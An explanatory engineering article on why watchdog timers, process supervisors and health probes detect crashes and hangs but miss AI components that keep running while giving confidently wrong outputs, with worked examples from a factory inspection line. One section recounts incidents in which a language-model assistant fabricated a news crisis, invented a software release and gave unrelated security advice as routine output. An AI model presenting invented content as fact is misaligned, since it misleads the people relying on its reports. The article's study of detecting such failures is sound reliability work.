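# The watchdog problem for AI systems: detecting a component that runs normally and gives wrong answers

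## How supervisors and watchdog timers decide that a program has failed

In computing, a watchdog is a device or program that checks whether another program is still running and restarts it if it has stopped. Embedded computers, such as those in space probes and engine controllers, have long had watchdogs because nobody is there to reset them by hand. Servers and cloud platforms run software that does much the same job. These tools work well for programs that crash or freeze. An AI component is a part of a system whose output comes from a learned model, together with the code that feeds and serves that model. It can also fail by giving wrong answers, sometimes with high stated confidence, while it keeps running and responding on time. The watchdog doesn't restart it, because the signal the watchdog monitors hasn't changed. The watchdog problem for AI systems is how to detect such a component.

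A process supervisor is a program that starts other programs and restarts them when they stop. A watchdog timer is a countdown that resets or restarts a system unless the software restarts the count in time. Many supervisors and all watchdog timers depend on a heartbeat, a periodic signal that shows a program is still running. Both tools test for liveness, which means that the program keeps running and responding, whether or not its output is right.

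Suppose a camera service on a factory line photographs 10 parts a second, and a learned model labels each one good or defective. If 1 part in 100 is actually defective, the model labels 36,000 parts an hour, of which about 360 are defective.

### Countdown hardware

A hardware watchdog timer is a clock-driven counter that counts down from a set number. The software has to restart the count by writing to the timer before it reaches zero. Engineers call this kicking, feeding or petting the watchdog. If the count reaches zero, the circuit acts, usually by resetting the processor. Texas Instruments, for example, makes chips in which the counter raises an interrupt at zero, and engineers can program that interrupt to reset the whole chip. Timeouts typically run from about ten milliseconds to a minute or more.

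*Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, an article by the Renesas engineer Christopher Semanson in *In Compliance Magazine*, gives the usual rule that the timeout should cover the longest task the software cannot interrupt, plus some margin. With that margin, a task can take three times as long as it should and go unnoticed if the program still kicks the watchdog before the deadline, because a basic watchdog catches only a complete stall. A program stuck in a tight loop will also go unnoticed if the loop contains the kick, because the watchdog never times out.

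A windowed watchdog catches that runaway loop because it also rejects a kick that comes too early. Semanson describes three limits: an earliest time, a latest time, and a final limit after which the device always resets the system. When a kick falls outside the window, many designs add to an error count and reset only when the count passes a threshold, so a system with one late task can recover by returning to its schedule. A higher-level supervisor can also read the count to spot a task that is chronically late.

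Timing alone can't show whether the right code ran. Designers of the most safety-critical systems (those at ASIL-D, the top level of the car industry's safety standard, or SIL 4, its industrial counterpart) often use a question-and-answer watchdog to check this. The watchdog sends the processor a number. The processor performs a fixed arithmetic or bitwise operation on it and returns the result within the time window, and the watchdog compares the reply with the answer it expects. One common version asks four questions in sequence. A designer can tie each answer to a different stage of the program, so that skipping a stage or running one out of order produces the wrong sequence of answers. Another version draws its questions from a pseudo-random generator, which allows many more question-and-answer pairs. The test covers the processor's arithmetic and the order in which its code runs. In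 the factory, the reply would depend on the watchdog's number, not on the photograph of the part.

A watchdog also has to keep working during the fault it is meant to detect. If it shares a clock with the processor and the clock stops, the countdown stops too. Safety analyses therefore often require the watchdog to have an independent clock, reliable power and a separate chip, according to In Compliance Magazine. Some watchdogs have two outputs with different timeouts. In Semanson's example of a motor controller, electrical noise makes the link to a sensor miscount clock edges and freeze. The first output resets the link after 50 milliseconds, and the second resets the full system if the main control loop sends no signal for 500 milliseconds. Many watchdogs keep a record of the cause through the reset, so that the start-up code can distinguish a missed deadline from a wrong answer and start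 in a safe mode after too many resets in a row.

### Heartbeats to systemd

On most Linux machines the process supervisor is systemd, which starts services and can run a software watchdog for each of them. An administrator turns the watchdog on by setting WatchdogSec to the longest permitted gap between heartbeats. The default, 0, disables it. Once start-up is complete, the countdown begins and the service has to keep sending the text WATCHDOG=1, which systemd's *sd_notify(3)* defines as an instruction to update the watchdog timestamp. The *sd_watchdog_enabled(3)* manual page recommends sending this message at intervals of half the timeout, which leaves room for a slightly late heartbeat.

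When the gap between heartbeats grows too long, systemd puts the service in a failed state and sends it SIGABRT, a signal that by default ends the process and makes the kernel save a copy of its memory for debugging. The Restart setting determines whether systemd then restarts the service. The default is "no", so a service with a watchdog and no restart rule stays stopped after its first missed heartbeat. With "on-failure", which systemd's documentation recommends for long-running services, systemd restarts the service after a missed heartbeat, a crash, a timeout or a non-zero exit code. A program returns an exit code when it ends, and 0 conventionally means that it finished normally. With "always", systemd also restarts a service that finished normally.

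The inspection service could run under this unit file, the text file in which systemd keeps a service's settings:

```ini
[Unit]
Description=Label parts good or defective
# Give up after 5 starts within 5 minutes
StartLimitIntervalSec=300
StartLimitBurst=5

[Service]
ExecStart=/opt/inspection/label-parts
# Count the service as started once it sends READY=1
Type=notify
# Allow a minute for the model to load
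TimeoutStartSec=60
# Longest permitted gap between heartbeats, in seconds
WatchdogSec=10
# Restart after any exit, crash or missed heartbeat
Restart=always
# Wait 2 seconds before each restart
RestartSec=2

[Install]
WantedBy=multi-user.target
```

The program itself loads the model, sends READY=1 and enters a loop:

```text
load the model
send READY=1
repeat for ever:
    repeat 50 times:
        take a frame from the camera
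        run the model on the frame
        send the label to the sorting gate
    send WATCHDOG=1
```

Fifty frames take five seconds, which is half of WatchdogSec, the interval the manual recommends. "Always" seems the better restart rule here because an inspection line has no normal finish. If the camera driver closed the stream and the program ended with exit code 0, "on-failure" would not restart it, and the line would run without inspection.

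The heartbeat's place in the code determines which failures will stop it. Here it comes after the labelling work, in the same loop, so a camera that stops delivering frames or a model call that never returns will also stop the heartbeat. A programmer could more easily send it from a separate thread on a timer, but then it would continue while the labelling loop hung. *Using systemd services of Type=notify with Watchdog in C* (sshow, 2018) describes a real case of the better arrangement, in a hackerspace vending machine whose card reader sometimes stopped reading. With the heartbeat tied to the function that polls the reader, a hang there would lead systemd to kill and restart the process.

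Suppose the model takes 20 seconds to load, and the service freezes just after a heartbeat. It takes 10 seconds for systemd to act, followed by a 2-second wait and 20 seconds of loading, so the outage lasts 32 seconds plus the time the memory dump takes. About 320 parts go by without a label, and about 3 of those are defective. If the fault is permanent and the service freezes again each time it has loaded, systemd refuses the sixth start, about 160 seconds after the first, and leaves the service in the failed state for a person to deal with.

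A service can also report an internal error by sending systemd the message WATCHDOG=trigger, which has been supported since version 243. Systemd then responds as if the service had missed a heartbeat. The programmer has to write the check that detects the error.

Kubernetes, which runs software in containers across many machines, has the same arrangement one level up. Its agent on each machine, the kubelet, can send heartbeats to systemd, as Kubernetes' *Kubelet Systemd Watchdog* explains. In that document's example, the timeout is 30 seconds, so the kubelet sends a heartbeat every 15. The kubelet in turn checks the containers on its machine by a different method.

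### Exit codes and probes

Some supervisors detect failure without a heartbeat. Supervisor, a process manager whose main program is supervisord, acts when a process dies. It launches each program as its own child, so the operating system sends it a SIGCHLD signal when the program dies, according to Supervisor's *Subprocesses*. By default, supervisord restarts a running program that exits with any code other than 0, according to Supervisor's *Configuration File*. If a program dies within a second of launch, supervisord counts this as a failed start and tries three more times, after waits of one, two and three seconds. If those attempts also fail, it moves the program to a state named FATAL, from which only a person can restart it.

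Supervisor has no such limit for a program that starts properly and dies later. It will restart the program endlessly if the configuration allows, which the manual calls "a feature, not a bug". A larger gap is that it doesn't detect a hung program. Because the program has not exited, supervisord receives no SIGCHLD and keeps listing it as RUNNING. The frozen inspection service that systemd would have killed within ten seconds could stay frozen all night under Supervisor.

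Kubernetes reverses the direction of the heartbeat by having the kubelet send a request to the container and wait for a reply. Kubernetes' *Liveness, Readiness, and Startup Probes* describes three such probes. If the liveness probe fails, Kubernetes restarts the container. If the readiness probe fails, the container keeps running, but Kubernetes stops sending it traffic until the probe succeeds again, which suits a temporary overload. The startup probe delays the other two until the program has started, which is useful for a component that has to load a large model. The sample configuration tolerates 30 failures at 10-second intervals, which allows five minutes for loading.

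Success has a very thin definition in all of these probes. The kubelet can check a container in any of four ways:

- It requests a web address, and any status code from 200 to 399 counts as success.
- It opens a network connection, and an open port is enough, even if the container closes the connection immediately.
- It runs a command inside the container, which has to end with exit code 0.
- It makes a remote procedure call over a protocol named gRPC, and the reply has to carry the status SERVING.

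When Kubernetes probes a program with a web request, success depends "solely" on the status code, according to the Kubernetes documentation. The kubelet reads at most 10 kilobytes of the reply's body and does not use it to judge the result. A redirect to a different host also counts as success, with a warning in the event log. If a team has defined no probe, the kubelet treats the result as success.

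The service's developers write the function that returns the status code, and it can test as much or as little as they like. In the demonstration server from Kubernetes' *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes*, the function returns 200 for the first 10 seconds after the container starts and 500 after that, purely to trigger a restart. Functions in real services often check only that the web server can respond.

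With the default settings, the kubelet probes a container every 10 seconds, allows 1 second for a reply and restarts the container after three failures in a row. It therefore takes about 21 to 31 seconds to act on a container that hangs, and a process that ignores the request to shut down can keep running for another 30 seconds. Shorter settings are risky because, as the Kubernetes documentation warns, a badly configured liveness probe can restart containers that are merely busy, which shifts their load to the others and may make those fail too.

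### Checkpoints in vehicle software

Car makers need finer supervision than this, since one control unit may run dozens of tasks, each with its own timing. AUTOSAR, the industry partnership that standardises software for such units, specifies a Watchdog Manager to provide it. Programmers place checkpoints in the code, and the program reports to the manager when it reaches each one. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2020) sets out three kinds of supervision. Alive supervision checks the timing of periodic work. Deadline supervision covers work that comes at irregular times, checking the time between two checkpoints against a minimum and a maximum. Logical supervision checks that the program reaches its checkpoints in the order the designers specified.

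All three types of supervision would suit the inspection service. Frame capture is periodic, so alive supervision would check that it happens about ten times a second. The sorting gate moves only when a defective part turns up, roughly once in ten seconds and at irregular intervals, so deadline supervision would check the time between the label "defective" and the gate's movement. Logical supervision would report an error if the gate moved before the model had produced a label.

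When the manager detects a violation, it can notify the affected software so that the software handles the error, reset the processor directly, or stop allowing kicks to the hardware watchdog, which then times out and resets the processor. The 2020 edition also let the manager restart or shut down one partition of the software while the rest kept running, but AUTOSAR declared this feature obsolete in 2021, according to its *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2023).

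### The fail-stop assumption

| Mechanism | Signal observed | Fault caught | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic hardware watchdog | Kick before the count reaches zero | Complete stall | Interrupt or reset |
| Windowed watchdog | Kick between an earliest and a latest time | Stall, or a task that runs too fast or too slow | Error count, then reset |
| Question-and-answer watchdog | Right reply inside the window | The same, plus faulty arithmetic or code that runs out of order | Error count, then reset |
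| systemd watchdog | WATCHDOG=1 within WatchdogSec | Hung service | SIGABRT, then a restart if the settings allow it |
| supervisord | Death of the child process and its exit code | Crash or unexpected exit | Restart |
| Kubernetes liveness probe | Status code, open port, exit code or SERVING | Deadlock or unresponsive server | Restart of the container |
| Kubernetes readiness probe | The same signals | Overload, or a dependency out of reach | No traffic until the probe succeeds |
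| AUTOSAR alive supervision | Timing of periodic checkpoints | Periodic task off its rhythm | Error handling in the software, or reset |
| AUTOSAR deadline supervision | Time between two checkpoints | Irregular task too fast or too slow | The same |
| AUTOSAR logical supervision | Order of checkpoints | Steps missing or out of order | The same |

Every mechanism in the table relies on what engineers call the fail-stop assumption, that a component either works correctly or stops in a way that others can detect. The more elaborate mechanisms also check whether a component runs late, early or in the wrong order, but they still treat it as working correctly if it shows none of these symptoms.

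Supervisors and watchdog timers assume that a failed program will crash or stop sending heartbeats, which is reasonable for much conventional software. A deadlocked program misses its heartbeat, and one that jumps to an invalid address usually crashes within moments. For errors they know how to test for, programmers can also bring software closer to fail-stop behaviour by having it test its own results and exit with an error code, or send WATCHDOG=trigger, when a test fails.

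CentOS, a Linux distribution with a project for cars, reasonably treats failure to pet the watchdog correctly or on schedule as a sign that a fault has occurred. But a heartbeat that arrives on time does not show that the program is free of faults. If the inspection model began to label every defective part good, the loop would still process its 50 frames in five seconds and send WATCHDOG=1.

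## Silent failure, and how it differs from crashes, slow faults and ordinary errors

Engineers had a class for the model that labels every part good long before they put learned models on factory lines. They sort failures by what the user of a service receives. The main classes in lecture slides by Wismüller, in *Distributed Systems*, apply to the inspection service like this:

- **Crash failure:** the server halts. The labelling program dies and the sorting gate receives no more labels.
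- **Omission failure:** the server leaves a request unanswered. One photograph never gets a label.
- **Timing failure:** the response falls outside the specified time. The label arrives after the part has passed the gate.
- **Value failure:** only the value of the answer is wrong. The label for a cracked part arrives on time and reads "good".
- **Byzantine failure:** the server gives random answers at arbitrary times.

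Supervisors and watchdog timers look for crashes, omissions and bad timing, but they don't check whether the output is correct. A confidently wrong output is a value failure with the same form as a correct output and the same or higher stated confidence.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) classifies each failure by whether the content or the timing is wrong, whether all users receive the same wrong service, how bad the consequences are, and whether the system signals the failure. Failures that look different to different users are called Byzantine, as when the gate receives "good" and the factory's records receive "defective" for the same part. A failure is signalled if, for example, the inspection program detects that a photograph is completely black and exits with an error code. If the program labels the black photograph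 "good" instead, the failure is unsignalled. The failure that watchdogs miss is an unsignalled content failure, and it's usually consistent, since everyone downstream gets the same wrong label.

"Silent failure" has nearly opposite meanings in dependability engineering and in recent writing on AI systems. For Avižienis and colleagues, a silent failure is one in which the system delivers no service at all, and a fail-silent system is one whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all of that kind. Lecture notes from the University of New South Wales distinguish fail-stop servers from fail-silent ones, whose clients do not know that the server has halted. If a fail-silent inspection service broke, it would stop sending labels, and a heartbeat tied to the labelling loop would stop too. In recent writing on AI systems, a silent failure is wrong output or missing work that raises no error signal,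 and the service may still be producing plenty of output.

### Gray failure

Cloud engineers call a fault that a health check misses a gray failure. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017), in *Gray Failure*, studied incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and concluded that gray failure was behind most of them. In their model, a system contains an observer, which checks whether the system is failing, and a reactor, which tries to repair it. The applications that use the system are outside it, and may be programs, users or operators. Gray failure occurs when at least one application finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy.

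| | Application finds the system healthy | Application finds the system unhealthy |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer finds it healthy** | No failure, or a minor latent one | Gray failure |
| **Observer finds it unhealthy** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or fail-stop failure |

One of their examples is a server whose request-handling module is stuck while its heartbeat module still works, the same flaw as a heartbeat sent from a separate thread. In another, virtual machines lost their network connections, for instance because of a driver bug. The remote manager still received their heartbeats, because an agent on the host computer relayed them without using the broken network path. The manager therefore classified the machines as healthy and did nothing until a user complained.

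Many gray failures are slow faults, in which a component such as a disk or a network link still works, but badly. These faults often get worse. A memory leak starts as a latent fault that nobody notices, then slows the applications, and the observer detects the problem only when the system goes down. Restarts can make things worse. Huang and colleagues describe a storage server that was short of capacity and kept crashing because a reporting bug hid the shortage from the storage manager. Each reboot made the server look healthy again, so the manager sent it more data and it crashed again. When the system took it out of service, the extra load pushed other servers into the same state.

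Huang and colleagues recommend closing the gap between the observer and the applications, for example by having the system measure what its users experience. That works when an application has detected a problem, such as a request that timed out. On the inspection line the application is the sorting gate, which has no means of distinguishing a cracked part from a sound one. It receives "good" and lets the part through. Neither the observer nor the application detects a fault, which puts the case in the top left cell of the table.

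Huang and colleagues first describe that cell as no failure, and later allow that it may contain a minor latent failure. Neither description fits a line that ships 360 defective parts an hour. Their table classifies cases by what two parties have detected, but identifying a wrong output that both accept also requires knowing whether the output is right. If a customer later returns a broken part, an application has detected the problem and the case becomes a gray failure, perhaps weeks after it began.

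### What "confident" can mean

Suppose the inspection service answers each request with status code 200 and a short message in JSON, a common text format for data:

```json
{"part": 48213, "label": "good", "score": 0.98}
```

People might call this answer confident because the model gave its label a score of 0.98, which looks like a 98% chance of being right. The score can be read that way only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 98% of the answers it scores at 0.98 are right.

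When people call a language model confident, they often mean its wording rather than the probability it gives its answer. "The casting has no cracks" sounds more certain than "I can't see any cracks, but the photograph is dark". A model can phrase an answer firmly even when it gives that answer a low probability.

Downstream software usually depends on the form of the response. The status code indicates success, the JSON is valid and the label is one of the two permitted words, so the gate's program acts on it. That program may never check the score, so a wrong label with a score of 0.51 would pass through just as this one did, although a monitor that used the score might stop it. Wrong answers are hardest to catch when they have both a valid form and a high score.

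### One wrong label and a failing component

No learned model is right every time, so a wrong label does not by itself show that the component has failed. If the factory's specification allows 1 wrong label in 100, a model that labels 36,000 parts an hour can get 360 of them wrong and meet the specification.

Avižienis and colleagues have terms for both levels. Any departure from correct service is a service failure, so the 360 wrong labels are 360 service failures. A dependability failure occurs when service failures become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable, which has not happened here. A supervisor that restarted the service after each wrong label would restart it every ten seconds on average, to no benefit.

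A monitor can therefore do either of two jobs. Per-output monitoring checks whether a given output is wrong. The gate needs this because it handles parts one at a time and could divert a doubtful one for a person to examine. Rate monitoring checks whether the share of wrong outputs has risen, without identifying the wrong ones. The maintenance team needs this to decide whether to clean the camera, retrain the model or stop the line.

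Rate monitoring doesn't have to be fast, and it usually can't be, because it needs a large sample. If an inspector checks 600 randomly chosen labels from a model with a true error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors is 6, but about one sample in twelve will contain 10 or more by chance. A model with a 2% error rate would produce 12 on average, so 600 labels may not be enough to tell the two models apart. With 6,000 labels, the expected numbers are 60 and 120, and chance typically moves each by only about 10, so the models are easy to distinguish. Even then, the inspector doesn't know which labels outside the sample are wrong. A good per-output monitor might stop many of those wrong labels, even while the component stays within its specification.

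### Three faults on the inspection line

Three faults show why it matters what the specification counts. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the healthy model makes no errors and correctly labels 360 parts an hour as defective.

In the first case, oil smears the lens and the model labels every part good. In the second, the factory changes supplier, and the surface of the new parts makes the model miss one defect in five. In the third, a software update shifts the labels by one place, so each label goes to the part behind the one photographed. The model still flags the usual share of parts, but the gate rejects the wrong ones.

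| Fault | Parts labelled defective per hour | Defects missed | Good parts rejected | Share of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Smeared lens | 0 | 360 | 0 | 1.0% |
| New supplier | 288 | 72 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Shifted labels | 360 | about 356 | about 356 | 2.0% |

The service stays within its specification even with the smeared lens. It misses every defect, but only 1 part in 100 is defective, so only 1 label in 100 is wrong. The new supplier's parts bring the error rate to 0.2%. Avižienis and colleagues allow for this by defining failure against what the system is for rather than its written description. A service can comply with its specification and still be unacceptable, in which case the specification has a fault. The factory should have set a separate limit on the share of defects missed. That share is 100% with the smeared lens, 20% with the new supplier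 and 99% with the shifted labels.

The faults also differ in what they change in the output. With a smeared lens, no single label looks odd, and 99% of them are right, but the "defective" labels stop. On a healthy line, the chance of seeing no defects is about 1 in 400 for a given minute and less than one in a trillion for a given five minutes. Someone who counted the "defective" labels would know within minutes that something had changed.

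The new supplier is a harder case. The hourly count falls from 360 to 288, and chance alone typically moves it by about 19, so the drop is probably real. But the count would also be 288 if the model missed nothing and 0.8% of the supplier's parts were defective. The count alone can't show whether the model is worse or the parts are better, so someone has to examine parts that the model passed.

Shifted labels don't change the count. The model also classifies every photograph correctly, so its scores are justifiably as high as before. The error comes from the code that delivers the label, which is part of the AI component even though it isn't learned. Only comparing the labels with the actual parts would reveal this fault.

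### Processors that miscalculate

Hardware can also cause silent failures. *Cores that don't count* (Govindaraju, 2021) describes "mercurial" processor cores, which pass the manufacturer's tests but later occasionally compute a wrong result, often with no other symptom. Engineers call this silent data corruption. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a program ending normally, with no sign of error, but with outputs that differ from those of an error-free run.

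Mitra and colleagues analysed Google's machines and estimate that about 1,000 chips in every million cause silent data corruption. The figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 across 11 platforms, and they consider these lower bounds because their tests miss some faulty chips. Meta (2025) gives a similar rate for its hardware, about one fault per thousand devices. It puts random bit flips, an older kind of fault that cosmic rays can cause, at one per million.

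A faulty chip gives right answers nearly all the time. Google added fine-grained checks to thousands of training jobs on machine-learning chips it knew were defective. The median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 45 days, so an engineer who tested such a chip for an afternoon would probably find nothing wrong.

In the inspection service, one bad multiplication could change a cracked part's label to "good" with a high score. Some corrupted values are easier to notice. Meta describes how NaN ("not a number") values spread through later calculations and can halt a whole training cluster. A wrong number in the normal range gives no such warning. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of faulty chips in language-model training, contrasts such errors with fail-stop ones because training continues from a corrupted state. According to Meta, the effect can then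 take weeks or months to notice. *Sketching the Error, Not the Product* (2026) cites evidence that permanent faults can distort a model's parameters without any anomaly in the loss, the error measure that engineers watch during training.

A question-and-answer watchdog tests a chip's arithmetic only on the questions it sends. Meta's engineers point out that these faults depend on the data as well as on voltage, temperature and the age of the device, and no test can cover every possible value. A chip could therefore answer the watchdog correctly and then make an arithmetic error while processing the next photograph.

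Watchdogs help find some bad chips, since a chip that corrupts data may also hang. Google lists watchdog timeouts among the signals it uses. On one widely used server platform, tests before deployment found 12% of the defective machines that Google eventually identified. Tests in service found another 29%, and analysis of suspicious events found 49%. Only checks that programmers had built into critical services caught the remaining 10%.

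### Silent failures in one agent runtime

There is much less evidence on silent failure in language-model systems. The most detailed account of a running system is Wu's *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026). Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant, built on language models, that carries out about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its owner by chat message. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator showed it as healthy. The system had 4,286 unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual pieces of code.

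In one incident, a nightly job used a language model to extract themes from about 290 notes. A malformed character in one note cut a request short, and the server returned error 400 (bad request). The job's logging code wrote the error message to the same channel as its results, so the program that collected the results stored the error text as a theme. A second model call, instructed to find connections between the themes, then produced a confident analysis of a nonexistent "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models). The assistant sent the analysis to its owner as a routine digest.

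Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning the system turns an internal error into coherent but false output. In Avižienis and colleagues' terms, the failure began as signalled, because the server returned an error code, and the pipeline converted it into an unsignalled content failure. The most important repair, sending the log messages to a separate channel, took a single redirection operator.

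Wu counts four of the 22 incidents as fabrication, but a model made something up in only three of them. In one of the other two, the assistant answered an unrelated question by telling its owner to change a security setting. In the third, it announced a software release that had never happened. In the fourth incident, a model call failed, and a simple text filter filled a weekly review with leftover headings while the program recorded the job as a success.

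Wu's largest class, with eight incidents, covers operational faults, such as a new job that never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule. It includes both ends of the range of silence that Wu reports, 13 hours to 60 days, although the paper also mentions a nine-hour outage. In the 13-hour case, the assistant wrote notes in a file named HEARTBEAT.md, which happened to be a control file. Its contents made the model answer every message with a fixed acknowledgement, which the gateway removed before delivery, so the owner received nothing, which a dependability engineer would also call silence. In the 60-day case, a backup failed because the operating system denied it access to the disk.

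A person noticed about 70% of the failures in the output, for example because a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but this follows from how the incidents were selected, since a failure caught by the tests would not have counted as silent. Wu acknowledges that the 70% is a rough figure from one system with an unusually attentive operator.

The classification has a similar weakness. Wu and Anthropic's AI model Claude ran the system, wrote the incident reports and classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Claude also drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. Wu has published the incident reports and the code, so others can check the counts, but they can't check for failures that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Some of those may have lasted longer than 60 days.

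## Why a heartbeat carries no information about correctness

An engineer who sees the inspection service's five-second heartbeat arrive learns that the loop is running, but has no more reason than before to trust the labels. The reasoning has three steps:

1. The code that sends the heartbeat runs whether or not the output is right.
2. A heartbeat is therefore equally probable in both cases.
3. Its arrival therefore gives no reason to revise the chance that the output is wrong.

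The third step follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let W mean that a fault is making the service label parts wrongly, R that it is labelling them properly, and H that the heartbeat arrived on time. Then:

$$\frac{P(W\mid H)}{P(R\mid H)}=\frac{P(H\mid W)}{P(H\mid R)}\times\frac{P(W)}{P(R)}$$

The odds of a fault after the heartbeat, P(W|H)/P(R|H), equal the odds before it, P(W)/P(R), multiplied by P(H|W)/P(H|R). This multiplier is the likelihood ratio, which measures how far the heartbeat should move the odds.

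Suppose the lens is smeared on one day in 1,000, so the odds of a smear are 1 to 999. If 99.99% of heartbeats arrive on time whether the lens is smeared or clean, the likelihood ratio for an on-time heartbeat is 0.9999/0.9999, or 1, and the odds stay at 1 to 999. Each later heartbeat also multiplies the odds by 1, so after all 17,280 of the day's heartbeats, the chance of a smeared lens is still 1 in 1,000.

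By contrast, a minute in which the service labels no part defective is evidence of a smeared lens. Such a minute is certain if the lens is smeared and has a chance of about 1 in 400 on a healthy line, so the likelihood ratio is about 400. One such minute raises the chance of a smeared lens from 0.1% to about 29%, and a second raises it above 99%.

### Faults that do stop the heartbeat

The first step of the argument isn't true of every fault, because some faults can both spoil the labels and stop the heartbeat. An invalid number can raise an exception that ends the program. A model can use up the machine's memory, so that the operating system kills the process, or become so slow that its calls time out.

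Suppose the chance of a fault that spoils labels is 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10 of these faults stops the heartbeat at once, and nothing else stops it. A heartbeat then arrives on time with probability 0.9 if there is a fault and 1 if there isn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.9, so an on-time heartbeat lowers the chance of a fault from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.9 in 1,000. Later heartbeats won't lower it further, because the remaining possible faults don't stop the heartbeat. For heartbeats to cut the odds of a fault to a tenth, nine in ten of these faults would have to stop them. An on-time heartbeat is therefore very weak evidence that the labels are right, although a missing one is good evidence that something is wrong.

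A question-and-answer watchdog changes this only slightly. A correct reply is some evidence against faulty arithmetic, but a smeared lens or a badly trained model has no effect on the reply, so the likelihood ratio for those faults is still 1.

A programmer can also make the heartbeat depend on the output by having the service check its labels and withhold the signal if the check fails. Medo64's *Systemd Watchdog for Any Service*, a blog tutorial, has a simple version of this. A wrapper script starts the service and, once a second, sends WATCHDOG=1 if the process still exists. The script also includes a web request to the service, but it is commented out. According to the tutorial, the wrapper solves nothing by itself and just moves the responsibility into the script.

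With this arrangement, the heartbeat is exactly as informative as the check. Suppose the inspection service withholds it after any minute without a "defective" label. For the three faults from the previous section, the numbers are:

| Fault | Chance that the check passes | Likelihood ratio of a heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | |
| Smeared lens | 0% | 0 |
| New supplier | 99.2% | 0.994 |
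| Shifted labels | 99.8% | 1 |

A heartbeat would now rule out a completely smeared lens, but it would still provide almost no evidence against the other two faults. The check would also fail on a healthy line about one minute in 400, or three to four times a day.

### Toyota's disputed watchdog

Barr, an expert witness for the plaintiffs in a trial over a fatal car crash, described a watchdog whose heartbeat had little connection with the computer's work. The engine computer in Toyota's 2005 Camry ran 24 tasks, small programs that should all stay alive. In his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, Barr states that the code that reset the watchdog timer was in a timer interrupt handler. The processor runs such a handler at fixed intervals, so it can keep resetting the watchdog after other tasks have died.

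Barr's slides list what happened when each task died, based on vehicle tests and analysis of the source code. The watchdog caught one of the 24 deaths. Eight others stalled the engine or cut its power, in some cases only after the driver moved a pedal. The remaining 15 went undetected in at least one test.

The most important task, which Barr calls Task X, calculated the throttle command and contained all five of the software's fail-safe modes. If Task X died, a separate task kept driving the throttle motor, possibly at the last command. In one test, a car set to hold 68 mph went above 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. Barr also says that if a memory error changed the throttle command, the software could not distinguish the result from a press on the accelerator. That would be a value failure, which a heartbeat can't reveal.

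Two years before the trial, a ten-month NASA study had found no electronic flaw that could open the throttle far enough to cause dangerous high-speed acceleration. NASA engineers had analysed more than 280,000 lines of Toyota's code. The only known causes were mechanical: pedals that stuck and pedals that floor mats could trap (U.S. Department of Transportation, 2019, re-posting a release from February 2011).

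Barr argued that NASA had wrong information. NASA believed that the processor's memory had error correction, but Barr said it did not. NASA also believed that the stack, the memory used for function calls, was at most 41% full, but he calculated 94%. His team spent about 18 months with the code, and he still could not identify with certainty the defect behind the crash. He argued that Task X had more likely than not stopped running without being detected.

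According to *Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013), the engine software was central to the trial, which Toyota lost on October 24, 2013. But the verdict is weak evidence about the software. The plaintiffs' lawyer told Safety Research & Strategies (2013) that it rested partly on skid marks, which he said showed that the driver was braking. An article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) argues that convincing but unsound technical arguments led the jury to an apparently incorrect conclusion. Its author discloses that carmakers later hired his company. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) criticized the official finding, complaining that regulators had made it extremely difficult for outsiders to check how they and NASA reached their conclusions.

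Barr and NASA disagree about what could have caused the accelerations. Barr's table covers only whether the watchdog would detect a task's death, and it could be correct even if no task ever died on the road.

### A status code in place of a heartbeat

Services built on language models often use a status code in the same way. *Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) studies gateways, programs that pass an application's requests to models from several providers. It points out that monitoring tools judge success by HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests. They count a request as successful if it returns status code 200 within an acceptable time, whatever the answer contains.

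Two of the five failures in their catalogue are silent. The first arose in their own test system, which kept all conversation histories in a shared store. The system almost always preserved the right context with 5 simultaneous conversations, but with 100, messages from one conversation ended up in another. The context was then right in only about 28% of cases, though every request still returned HTTP status 200, the code for success.

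The second example came from a public bug report. When a model called several tools at once, the gateway gave every call the same index number, so the application joined their arguments into one malformed string. The error appeared only on the next turn of the conversation, where it looked like a network problem.

The evidence is limited because the catalogue has only five entries, and the best-documented silent failure occurred in a stress test with a simulated provider. In both silent cases, the model worked correctly and the code around it corrupted its input or output. Pandey and Singh also include a category for failures in the model's own behaviour, but it is empty because they found no report that met their standard of evidence. They think this is partly because such failures are hard to distinguish from the normal variation in a model's answers.

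### Watchdogs that test the program's own operations

*Comprehensive and Efficient Runtime Checking in System Software through Watchdogs* (Lou, Huang and Smith, 2019) argues for a much more thorough software watchdog, which is part of the program and runs alongside its main work. The watchdog contains checkers, each written for one part of the program. Hooks in the main code copy current data to the checkers, so they test the program in its present state. If a checker hangs, crashes or finds an error, the watchdog treats this as a sign of a fault.

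Running the checks alongside the work keeps them from delaying it. In one gateway from Pandey and Singh's catalogue, the health check instead ran a database query that blocked all other requests until it finished, which caused small outages.

Lou and colleagues compare three types of checker:

| Checker | Method | Completeness | Accuracy | Locates the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Calls the program's public functions with prepared input | Weak | Perfect | No |
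| Signal | Monitors an indicator such as memory use | Modest | Weak | Roughly |
| Mimic | Copies important operations from the program and runs them | Strong | Strong | Yes |

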